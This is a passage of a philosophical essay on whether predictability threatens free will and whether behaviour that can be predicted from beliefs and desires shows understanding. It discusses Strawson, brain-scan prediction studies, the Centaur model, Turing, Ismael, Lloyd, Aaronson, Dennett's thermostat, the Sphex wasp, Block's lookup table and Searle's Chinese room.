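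List says that if a system is so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals is practically infeasible, we have as much reason to attribute free will to it as to people. This has the same weakness as Dennett's first reason for excluding the lectern, because what is feasible depends on who is explaining. A system could lose its free will because its engineers got a faster computer that made such explanations feasible. List could avoid this by relying on whether the system's goal-like states make a difference to what it does, which doesn't depend on who is explaining. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

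His conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Free will in his sense doesn't require consciousness, and he thinks companies have it. It isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. He accepts that many current systems act only when prompted, and compares them to a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant until it wakes.

### Being managed

Even if prediction by itself takes nothing away from people, they probably dislike the idea so much partly because of what they expect the predictor to do next. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding a person. In ordinary dealings, we respond to other people's goodwill or ill will with gratitude, resentment, forgiveness or hurt feelings. If someone treads on my hand, it hurts just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent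 it only in the second case. The other way is the *objective attitude*, in which we see a person as something to manage, treat or train. We may fear, pity or fight him, but we can't really quarrel or reason with him.

A shop that predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them a discount at the right moment has something like the objective attitude towards them. So does a man who chooses a compliment for his wife because he knows it will put her in a good mood. Neither has to predict very accurately. The friend who is sure you won't take the £1,000 may predict you much better, but he trusts you and isn't trying to manage you. People fear being managed, and prediction makes that easier, but predicting someone is not the same as managing them.

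Strawson denied that determinism should lead us to take the objective attitude towards everyone. We take it when someone is very young or seriously deranged, or sometimes as a relief from the strain of involvement. We never take it because we have concluded that the person's behaviour had causes, and determinism can't imply that everybody is abnormal. He also doubted that we could keep it up for long. An incompatibilist can reply that our excuses may rest on a principle that applies more widely than we have noticed. If we excuse a deranged man because he couldn't help what he did, determinism might show that nobody can help what they do. But most deranged people we excuse have lost some ability to respond to reasons, and an ordinary person hasn't lost it just because their behaviour has causes.

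### How predictable are people?

The best-known real forecasts of people's choices come from brain scanners. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and their colleagues asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. A computer could predict which button they would press from patterns of activity in the frontal cortex several seconds before they reported deciding. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the terms of Dennett's bar code, that is a faint pattern, since the predictions would shorten a record of 100 presses only from 100 bits to about 97.

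Even that small advantage may have little to do with reading decisions. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a person's previous presses predict the next one about as well, because people are bad at choosing randomly. The scanner might have picked up traces of the last choice or a drift towards the next one. Recordings from inside the brain predict decisions more accurately over shorter periods. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that by recording single neurons in epilepsy patients, they could detect an impending decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients said they had made it.

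These experiments asked people to do something for which they had no reason, such as pressing the left button rather than the right. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared such arbitrary choices with choices about which of two charities should receive a real donation of $1,000. The readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that often precedes spontaneous movements, appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered. This gives us reason to doubt that button presses are a good model for decisions about jobs or marriages. And if a scanner did predict those decisions perfectly, it might do so by tracking the person's deliberation, which would make it no more of a threat than the neurologist. Most people asked to imagine such a scanner in studies seem to agree.

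Much cruder methods already predict some behaviour far better. Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010) analysed the movements of about 50,000 mobile phone users and calculated that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's whereabouts at most 93% of the time. They estimated this limit from how regular the records were, and no actual program achieved it. The limit is high mainly because people sleep at home and go to work, which they generally do for good reasons.

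The most ambitious attempt to predict choices in general is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a large language model made by Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a description of the task and what the person has done so far. For people left out of the training data, its predictions were better than those of specialised psychological models in almost every experiment where the researchers compared them. It could also predict choices in some tasks that had a new story or a changed structure.

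The researchers scored each model by the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur scored about 0.44, the specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Random guessing would give 50% with two options, and less with more. The best general predictor of 2025 was therefore clearly better than its rivals, but it left much of what people do in simple laboratory games unexplained. Some of this may be noise that no predictor could remove.

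Several psychologists doubt that Centaur predicts people in the right way. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Others found that when it generates a whole series of choices without a real person's earlier choices to guide it, it behaves differently from human participants. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option. A participant who understood the new instructions would have picked it, but Centaur often kept giving the answers people had given to the original task.

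This last result puts a real predictor through the test of the four forecasters. In these cases Centaur behaved more like the insurer than the friend. That is a weakness in Centaur as a theory of how people choose, but it doesn't count against the people, who would presumably have read the new instructions and followed them.

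## Does unpredictability show that there is an agent?

Unpredictability might show that a system has a mind, even if predictability doesn't show that it lacks one. Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could originate nothing suggests a similar idea. If the Engine only carries out orders, whoever gave the orders should know what it will do, and only something with a mind of its own could do something they didn't expect.

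Douglas Hartree had quoted Lovelace's remark in 1949. Turing agreed with him that she had no reason to expect more from the machines she knew about, but that this did not settle what later machines could do. He added an argument that he thought had probably not occurred to her. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any machine that moves in definite steps from one state to the next. If any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so too.

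Some people say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he calculated in a hurry and took risks, such as assuming that the voltage in two places was the same. A critic might say that the surprise was Turing's own creative act and no credit to the machine. Turing answered that finding a person or a book surprising takes just as much of a creative act. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

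This answers the objection, but it doesn't make surprise good evidence of a mind. Turing was surprised because he hadn't calculated carefully enough. A more careful engineer would have checked the voltages and expected the result, and it would be odd if that made the machine less original.

### Hidden rules and thrown dice

Turing's small program on the Manchester computer is a better example, because nobody could predict its replies by being careful. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another. Turing used it to show that we may fail to find the laws of a system's behaviour even when they exist. He allowed the observer a thousand years, which at two seconds a reply is enough to collect about 16 billion replies, or one for every 630,000 possible inputs.

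The observer's main problem is too little computing power, though, not too few replies. Each reply carries about 53 bits, so twenty carry more than the 1,000 bits that Turing's program apparently occupied. Someone who knew how the computer worked and had unlimited computing power could try every possible program of that size and discard any that gave a wrong reply. After a few dozen replies, the programs left would probably give the same reply to nearly all the remaining numbers. So the program is predictable in principle, even though it is unpredictable in practice.

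A computer that throws dice may be unpredictable in principle as well. Turing reported that people sometimes credited such a machine with free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives a good reason for Turing's reluctance. People usually toss a coin when they can't make up their minds, and the result then settles the matter for them. In the 1920s and 1930s, Eddington and another physicist, Arthur Compton, hoped that quantum mechanics would allow for free will by adding chance to the brain, but according to Lloyd both later retreated from this view.

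Turing wanted a random element in learning machines, but only as a way of searching. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. You can count up from 51 or guess at random. Only 81 works, so counting finds it in 31 tries, while guessing takes 149 on average. But guessing is useful when there are many solutions and a systematic search might begin with a long stretch that contains none. Turing thought that intelligent behaviour departed only slightly from the complete discipline of a calculation, not enough to become random.

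### A device that does the opposite

A two-line program can also be unpredictable without a hidden rule or a random element. The first line reads an announced prediction of what the program will print, which must be 0 or 1. The second prints 1 minus that number, so the program prints 1 if you announce 0 and 0 if you announce 1. No announced prediction can be correct, even though the program is fully determined and anyone can read its code.

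Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a counterpredictive device. She imagines a box that flashes red when the prediction entered into it is green, and green when the prediction is red. Newton's laws would allow someone to build such a box.

The problem arises only when you tell the device your forecast. If you know that somebody else is about to announce 0, you can write "1" on a card, keep it in your pocket, and be certain of being right.

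Many systems react to predictions without being unpredictable in this way. Suppose that when a newspaper announces that a share p of people will vote, the share who actually vote is 0.7 − 0.4p, because some people stay at home if they expect a high turnout. If the newspaper announces 60%, only 46% vote. If it had announced 46%, nearly 52% would have voted. But there is one announcement that comes true:

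p = 0.7 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5.

Even if people are as contrary as the device, so that a share 1 − p votes when the newspaper announces p, an announcement of 50% will come true. In general, if turnout changes with the announcement without sudden jumps, at least one announcement must come true. The device can defy every prediction because it has only two possible outputs and jumps from one to the other, so it can't print one half, the value at which a prediction would be correct.

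Whoever makes the announcement controls the device completely, even though it may look defiant. They can get a 1 by announcing 0. A person who always did the opposite of what others predicted would also be very easy to manage. Parents do something similar when they tell a contrary toddler that he surely won't want his peas.

### Two calculators in a race

In 1960, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay defended free choice by appealing to the effect of telling people predictions about themselves. Suppose a brain scientist uses the current state of your brain to work out exactly what state it will be in when you choose. Believing the forecast would change the brain state that the scientist started from, so the forecast might be wrong. The scientist could perhaps find a forecast that allowed for your believing it, like the newspaper's 50%. But that forecast might be false if you didn't believe it,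 so you wouldn't be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that until you choose, no complete description of your future is one you would be bound to accept, even if your brain is as mechanical as a clock.

This is probably right about complete descriptions of a brain, but we seldom care about those. If a friend tells an honest woman that she won't steal the £1,000 on the table, hearing it will change her brain slightly, but she will still leave the money there. The friend's prediction is true whether or not she believes it.

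In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven tried to show that people could escape prediction even if nobody told them the forecast. In his argument, someone who wants to avoid being predicted has the same information as the predictor, works out what the predictor will conclude, and then does something else. As David Lewis and Jane Richardson describe Scriven's thesis in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), this unpredictability doesn't depend on indeterminism in physics or on any limit to what the predictor knows or can calculate.

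Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed that both people could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, the avoider has to work out what the predictor will conclude, and each calculation has to include the other. Suppose, to simplify, that each person needs to do at least one step more than the other. If the predictor does x steps and the avoider does y, then for both to finish we need x > y and y > x, which is impossible. So in any real contest at least one of them will fail to finish. If the predictor can do more steps, he will predict the avoider correctly, and if the avoider can do more, he will escape prediction.

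Scriven's argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that, for any predictor with a fixed amount of computing power, there could be an avoider with enough extra power to escape it. It doesn't follow that some avoider could escape every predictor. A fast computer would presumably have no trouble predicting most people who tried to outguess it in their heads.

### A predictor inside the world

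Ismael avoids this race by making the predictor announce its forecast, so extra time and computing power don't help. But this seems puzzling. If the world is deterministic, a predictor that knew the world's complete state yesterday could deduce what the red and green box will do today, yet the box will do the opposite of what the predictor announces.

Ismael's solution has two parts. The first is that no predictor inside the world could know the world's complete state. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events, however long, is enough to determine which light will flash, because something not on the list might arrive and interfere. The predictor would also need to know that the list is complete, and nobody inside the world can learn this by collecting more events.

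In special relativity the limit is more definite. Suppose the predictor stands next to the box and wants to know what it will do in one minute. Light travels about 18 million kilometres in a minute, so anything within that distance could affect the box by then. But news from 18 million kilometres away would take the full minute to arrive, too late for a prediction. Ismael goes further and denies that these distant events have "already" happened, because in relativity there is no objective fact about whether they come before or after the present moment here. The complete state of the world can still fix everything that happens later, but on her view the events in a predictor's own past do not.

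This shows that no predictor inside the world can be certain of the future, but that uncertainty probably isn't what keeps anyone from being predicted. Distant events are unlikely to disturb a box in a well-shielded laboratory. If a machine told us in sealed letters what we would do tomorrow and was right 999,999 times in a million, few of us would be reassured that the speed of light kept it from being certain.

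The second, more important part of Ismael's solution is that the announcement is one of the causes of what the box does. To predict the box, the predictor must therefore first predict its own announcement. But whatever it predicts it will announce will be wrong, and changing the announcement makes the new one wrong too. The task is impossible even with complete information about the past. Any announcement the predictor is forced to make will be false, unless the box breaks.

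The same effect can also work in a predictor's favour. A predictor can't correctly answer "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", but it can't be wrong when asked "What answer are you about to display?", so it can display any answer. Ismael thinks our own decisions are like this. You don't always do what you decide to do, but whatever you decide, it is true that you decided it. Other people have to find evidence about your decision, whereas you can just make it. This helps explain a difference that interested Anscombe. "I'm going to be sick" is a forecast based on evidence, whereas "I'm going to go for a walk" helps bring about what it describes.

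Ismael suggests that our ability to defeat any prediction we are told captures the sense in which we are free. The two-line program has that ability too, but Ismael notes that a more sophisticated system could decide whether to defeat a prediction in the light of its other desires. If someone tells a woman that she will take the 8:15 train, she may take it because she has a meeting, or miss it on purpose to win a bet. She usually won't try to prove the prediction wrong, but her response is good evidence of agency either way because it depends on her reasons.

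### Can you find out what you will decide without deciding?

Lloyd argues that even someone who doesn't want to defeat predictions can't generally know a decision in advance. He represents anyone or anything that makes decisions as a "decider", a program that takes a description of a problem and answers yes or no.

Suppose every possible decider has a number, and let d(k) be decider d's answer to problem k, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Deciders must answer within a time limit T, and silence counts as no. Suppose also that some general method predicts every decider's answers correctly and never takes longer than T. Let f(d, k) be its prediction of d(k).

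1. We could use the method to build a new decider, g. Given any number k, g works out what decider k would answer to problem k, and gives the opposite answer, so g(k) = 1 − f(k, k).
2. If the method finishes within T, then so does g, which only adds a reversal at the end. (Lloyd ignores the time the reversal takes.) So g is one of the deciders that the method is supposed to predict.
3. Give g its own number. The method predicts f(g, g), but g answers 1 − f(g, g), so the prediction is wrong.
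4. So no general method can predict every decider correctly and always finish within T.

In effect, g is a counterpredictive device with the predictor built into it. If there is no time limit, Lloyd gets a stronger result from Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In that case, no general method of prediction exists, however slow.

These results show only that any general method for predicting decisions must be slow or wrong about some of them. You can often predict a particular decider's answer without going through its whole decision process. For example, if a decider counts to a billion and then says yes to everything, anyone who reads the program can predict its answer at once. Lloyd therefore sometimes claims more than the results show, as when he writes that you "can't short cut the decision making process".

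Lloyd himself gives a better counterexample. For years he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half portion of chile rellenos every time. His wife always knew he would. She presumably didn't simulate his brain, and she may well have known before he opened the menu.

Ismael objects that Lloyd's appeal to computation is unnecessary. Even if you could simulate your own decision very quickly, you would learn the result before you decided and could then do something else. That is true if you are inclined to act against the prediction. Lloyd's argument adds the possibility that no fast simulation exists, though we can't use it to identify which decisions lack one.

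Lloyd mainly wants to explain why we *feel* free. In his "Turing test", you ask yourself whether you make decisions, whether you do so by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate, whether you can at least partly model your own behaviour and other people's, and whether you can predict your own decisions. Anyone who truthfully answers yes, yes, yes and no is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system comes close to passing, since it has to run its algorithms to determine how it will allocate memory. He also points out that someone could build a trivial machine to give the four right answers, and that we needn't believe its answers.

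This is a plausible explanation of the feeling, but the feeling seems to be poor evidence of anything more. Lloyd felt free at Josie's because he didn't know what he would order. His wife did know, and that didn't make his order any less a choice.

### The sealed envelope

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) thinks that none of these arguments deals with the predictions that ought to worry us. If Alice wants to predict what Bob will do, she can't always tell him her forecast, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. Aaronson notes that she doesn't need much more computing power than Bob, since a program using n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that uses n² steps. For an input of a million symbols, that is about 0.14% more steps, ignoring constant factors. If the sealed forecasts were always right, he thinks,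 Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had seen them in advance.

Aaronson therefore asks whether physics would let anyone collect enough information about Bob without destroying him. He is looking for what he calls Knightian unpredictability, after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody can reliably say even how probable the outcomes are. Suppose a program crashes whenever its random number generator produces 3456. The programmer can work out how often that will happen. If the program crashes whenever a user types 3456, she can't, because she doesn't know what users care about. Aaronson agrees with Turing and Lloyd that ordinary randomness does not help establish free will. A radioactive nucleus decays unpredictably, but its behaviour follows exact statistical laws and nobody thinks it has free will.

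He regards Knightian unpredictability as necessary for free will, though not sufficient. He has no objection to impersonal laws governing everything Bob does. What troubles him is the possibility of an actual machine that predicts all Bob's choices, or gives accurate probabilities for them. His reasons are roughly these:

- If we could predict Bob completely in practice, we would fully understand what makes him tick, and it would be hard to see why we should still credit him with free will.
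- A perfect predictor of Bob would respond to every situation exactly as he does, so no test could distinguish it from a second copy of him. We would then face questions about which one is Bob, or whether he could travel to Mars by having a machine there build a copy while another destroyed the original.

The first reason is close to the exposed-rules argument and has the same weakness. If the machine predicts that Bob will give up his seat because he notices that another passenger is ill, a complete understanding of Bob's behavior will include his concern for sick passengers. The second reason raises a real problem about identity, but it hardly suggests that Bob isn't an agent. If predicting him perfectly requires making something that weighs the same considerations and reaches the same decisions, that thing is probably an agent too.

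Whether a being can be copied might still matter for other reasons. Aaronson suggests that if people could restore a simulated brain from a backup, deleting one copy would be at worst like damaging property, whereas deleting the last copy would be like murder. If physics prevents anyone from copying a human brain, then every person is irreplaceable, unlike an ordinary program. That would give us a reason to treat unpredictable beings with more care, but it assumes there is something in them worth keeping.

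Whether brains have this kind of unpredictability is an open question. Aaronson proposes that some of it could come from tiny quantum details left over from the early universe, which he calls freebits. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, and chaotic processes in the brain might amplify such details until they affected what a person does. Aaronson says he is sceptical of this picture himself and mainly wants to show that it is coherent and that experiments could refute it.

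Aaronson also gives the best objection to it. In his example, a deterministic computer converses as well as a person, and a gerbil sits in a box across the room. Sensors record the gerbil's movements, and the computer uses them to break ties when two options seem about equally good. If gerbils are unpredictable in Aaronson's sense, the computer has both intelligence and the right sort of unpredictability. Disconnecting the gerbil would then take away the computer's capacity for freedom. This seems absurd, since the gerbil knows nothing about the conversation and contributes nothing to the computer's intelligence.

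Aaronson replies that the gerbil is separate from the computer, whereas it may be impossible to remove the unpredictable part of a brain without damaging the person's thinking. That may be so, but it only shows that the noise would belong to the person. Noise that tips a decision is still no better than Hobart's demon, even if it can't be removed.

Years earlier, Aaronson had written a program that guessed which of two keys, G or H, a person would press next. People could press the keys in any order they liked. The program based each guess on what they had pressed after similar sequences, and it was right about 70% of the time. If the two-line program took a person's place, with 0 for G and 1 for H, and received each guess before pressing a key, Aaronson's program would never be right, so by the standard of unpredictability the two-line program would be a better agent than any of the people.

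## What does understanding require beyond behaviour that beliefs and desires predict?

If we can't tell whether a system has a mind from how predictable it is, something else must make the difference. Meeting Dennett's definition of a believer doesn't seem to be enough for understanding. In *True Believers*, he is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. We can predict the thermostat very well this way, but nobody would say that it understands central heating.

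### What is a thermostat's belief about?

Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then takes most of this back because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it can "believe" that some quantity A is F or G, and that if it wants A to be more F, it does K. Its states are about this boiler only because somebody attached it to this boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train with other connections.

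Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also lets it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. It can now reach the state we called "the room is cold" in several ways, and that state affects several of its decisions. This makes the state much harder to reinterpret. Recognising shivering people and knowing about Winnipeg wouldn't help a device fill a tank, so the improved thermostat would work badly if we attached it to one.

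These additions never narrow the possibilities to one, even for people. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If somebody instantly swapped you with your double on Twin Earth, you wouldn't notice. Your beliefs are about the boiler in your own cellar partly because that is where you live. But you would notice a move to any planet that wasn't an almost perfect copy of this one, whereas a simple thermostat would work in many different places.

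Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give a real example of a state that is easy to reinterpret. A vending machine built to accept US quarters will also accept Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. If we ship the machine to Panama, a quarter-balboa will put it into the same physical state as a quarter did, but accepting a quarter will now count as a mistake. Some philosophers, including John Searle, conclude that a machine's states mean only what its users take them to mean, whereas human thoughts have a meaning of their own.

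The improved thermostat suggests instead that the vending machine's state is easy to reinterpret because the machine can do so little with a coin. A tourist from Ohio, by contrast, would read the writing on the balboa and realise it wasn't a quarter.

Dennett describes a constraint that works in both directions. The device needs a particular kind of environment, and if the environment changes, the device detects this and changes its own state to suit. Someone could object that a key fits only one lock, yet nobody thinks the key is about the lock. But a key meets only the first half of Dennett's condition, because it stays the same when a locksmith changes the lock. Searle would say that meeting both halves still isn't enough.

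### Competence without comprehension

Dennett wrote that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world. In later work, including *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he described the abilities of systems lower on this scale as "competence without comprehension". A cuckoo chick benefits from pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know why this helps. Dennett thought that comprehension came in degrees and was made of further competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that some creatures have as well.

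Suppose a girl has just learnt long division and gets the right answers by following the steps. A year later, she can see that 4,212 ÷ 12 can't be 3,510. She checks her answers by multiplying, works out how many coaches a school trip needs, and explains to her brother what the remainder is. There may have been no particular day when she began to understand division, but she clearly understands it better than she did, and better than a calculator does, even though the calculator divides much faster.

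A critic could point out that any one of these new skills might be mechanical too. She might have learnt the explanation by heart, for example. But it is much less plausible that she learnt them all separately, particularly if she can also deal with problems nobody prepared her for. If the same knowledge is behind all these skills, we have good reason to say she understands division.

### How stupid is the wasp?

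The usual example of competence without comprehension is the *Sphex* wasp, which is said to inspect its burrow again every time an experimenter moves its cricket.

As with the forecasts about the £1,000, the wasp's predictability counts against understanding because the prediction stays correct when her reasons change, not simply because we can predict what she will do. She has just inspected the burrow and has no reason to inspect it again, but she does so anyway.

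Real wasps are less rigid than this. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 reported the wasp that went back in forty times. When Fabre tried the same trick on another colony of the same species, the wasps soon began dragging their crickets straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of a different species on three days. The wasp stopped inspecting after they had moved her prey four times on the first day, four on the second and seven on the third.

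Cognitive scientists mostly got the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who presented endless repetition as what these wasps always do. His likely source described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version several times and was still using the word "sphexish" for rigid behaviour in 2003.

Jane Brockmann published a much more careful test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

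Repeating the visit may also be more sensible than it looks. Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab their prey. These wasps have a reason to go back in even if they have just inspected the burrow. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey stopped it from getting stuck in the entrance. We can't tell whether behaviour is rigid in a way that counts against understanding unless we know what it is for.

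The same insect can also be rigid in one task and flexible in another. The ethologist Gerard Baerends could make a related wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, repeat herself up to twenty times. But she looks after several nests at once and adjusts how many caterpillars she brings to each after a single visit to check on the larva and its food. Keijzer's history is therefore no reason to abandon the test of whether behaviour changes when reasons change. It shows that wasps pass it more often than philosophers had supposed, which fits Dennett's idea of degrees better than the anecdote did.

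### Looking everything up

A machine might respond to every change in its reasons and still not understand anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that start with those three sentences.

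Block suggests that the programmers could base the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then chat as sensibly as she does, but he thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of and put on the list. He also argues that a similar machine could control a robot, since senses like ours can distinguish only a finite number of stimuli in a finite time.

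Block's verdict doesn't depend on determinism. His first machine picks its replies at random, so even someone with the whole list couldn't always predict them. In a second version, the programmers store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. That machine could be deterministic, and Block thinks it is no more intelligent than the first. He objects to how both machines produce their replies. If such a machine came into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers, he would call it just as unintelligent.

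But he does not require intelligent beings to think as we do. He would count Martians as intelligent if they learnt our languages and wrote for our journals, even if psychologists discovered that their minds worked very differently from ours.

### How long is the list?

Nobody could ever build such a machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

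(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

The machine that stores one reply to each remark needs less space, because only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities, but it would still need about 10^750 entries. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so even if we could store one reply on each atom, we would run out of atoms when the judge typed her sixth sentence.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge to type up to 500 characters at a time. Even after limiting her mostly to common words, he estimates that she could type any of about 10^367 messages in a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 10^185 Planck volumes, which are tiny units of space far smaller than an atom. Fifty turns would bring the number of conversations to about 10^18,350. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, which doesn't quite match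 his own figure for one turn.)

Block replies that his machine needs only to be logically possible. He is attacking the view that being intelligent *is* being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. One imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is, even if the example is physically impossible. I think this is a good reply. But the count does refute another claim that people often use the example to support, that a machine we are actually talking to might be looking up all its answers. A machine that can keep up a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour must be producing at least some of its answers another way.

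Dennett objected at a conference in 1978 that Block's opponents could add a condition. They could say that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly and the number of things it has to store or search doesn't grow exponentially. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system processes information. He also thought the new condition was either too strict or too weak. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not meet the condition, because our own methods may only postpone that growth. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, a machine like his might meet the condition with a smaller vocabulary and a few programming tricks.

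The second half of this answer is weak. McDermott argues that nobody has found tricks that would make the table much smaller without solving the real problems of artificial intelligence. In his example, a judge says his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program could store the name and retrieve it when asked. The table instead needs a complete set of later conversations for Pradeep, another for Michio and another for every other name the judge might have given.

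In *True Believers*, Dennett gave his own reason for inferring something about a system's internal structure from its behaviour. The brain has a finite number of cells, yet it can keep learning new words and new ways of behaving. He concluded that it must represent things in some general and economical way, though he wasn't certain that this resembled a language. He therefore thought that his definition of a believer "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of anything that meets it.

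Dennett could have used the improved thermostat, in which a single state affected many decisions, to explain what the table lacks. Nothing in the table affects many replies in the way that a person's belief about Pradeep's name does. If an ordinary program stored the wrong name for Pradeep, it would get his name wrong whenever it used it, but if one of the table's entries contained the wrong name, all its other replies would still be correct.

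### Could the table be a program in disguise?

McDermott thinks people dismiss the table too easily. Suppose scientists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. We could in principle transform it automatically, replacing more and more of its calculations with stored results, until only the table was left. If we would say that the program had beliefs, McDermott sees no reason to deny them to the table. He could answer the point about Pradeep by saying that the machine remembers the name because it is in the Pradeep part of the table.

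This makes the comparison with a toaster less convincing, because most people picture the simple lookup program and forget about the enormous table. But a gradual change can still remove something important. If we replaced a calculator with a book listing every product it can display, the book would contain the same answers but wouldn't multiply. McDermott's argument shows that we need to know which features of the original program mattered before we can say whether the table has lost them.

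*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason. It argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. That behaviour has some visible limits. For example, a table finished last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that an intelligent person who had spent 25 years on a desert island couldn't either. This is fair, but the islander could learn the news from us and then apply it to questions nobody had anticipated. The table could appear to do this only if its programmers had already imagined us telling it the news.

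Block also describes a machine that avoids the table's exponential growth. It calculates how every particle in your body would move and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. He thinks the machine wouldn't be doing philosophy when it imitated you doing philosophy, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. His case is much weaker here than it is for the table, because the simulation would have to track the causes and effects of everything in your brain, including whatever makes you remember someone's name.

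### A body run from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks and behaves like an ordinary person but has no brain. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, using a vast list of instructions that specify how a typical human with any particular history would respond to any stimulus. Most people would say that this marionette has no thoughts, even though we could predict it from the intentional stance as well as we predict our friends.

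The example combines remote control with a lookup table, and it is easier to judge if we separate them. In *Where Am I?*, a story from 1978, Dennett imagined that surgeons had moved his brain to a vat in Houston and that it controlled his body by radio. The body's behaviour would still express his thoughts. If the computer on Mars did everything that a brain does, it would be reasonable to say that there was a thinker whose body was on Earth, so the distance doesn't seem to matter.

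The verdict would still be the same if the instructions sometimes told the computer to choose by tossing a coin, because it depends on the list. The marionette therefore raises the same question as Block's machine. It differs from the Martian puppets that Stich discussed, whose operators understand what they are doing, because nobody on Mars need be thinking about what the marionette's body should do.

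This is a problem for Dennett's definition if it covers every conceivable case, since the marionette's behaviour meets it perfectly. He can reply that no such list could exist in our world, as with Block's table. I think he would do better to accept that the definition is a reliable way to *find* believers, and that being a believer also depends on how one's states work together.

### The man who doesn't know Chinese

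Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, goes further than Block and Peacocke in arguing that no program could produce understanding, however well organised it was. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. People outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

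This verdict doesn't depend on determinism. If the rules sometimes told Searle to throw a die, he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also thinks brains are machines that understand things. In his view, they understand because of their biological causal powers, which a program lacks because it only manipulates symbols according to their shape.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that if the man memorised all the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

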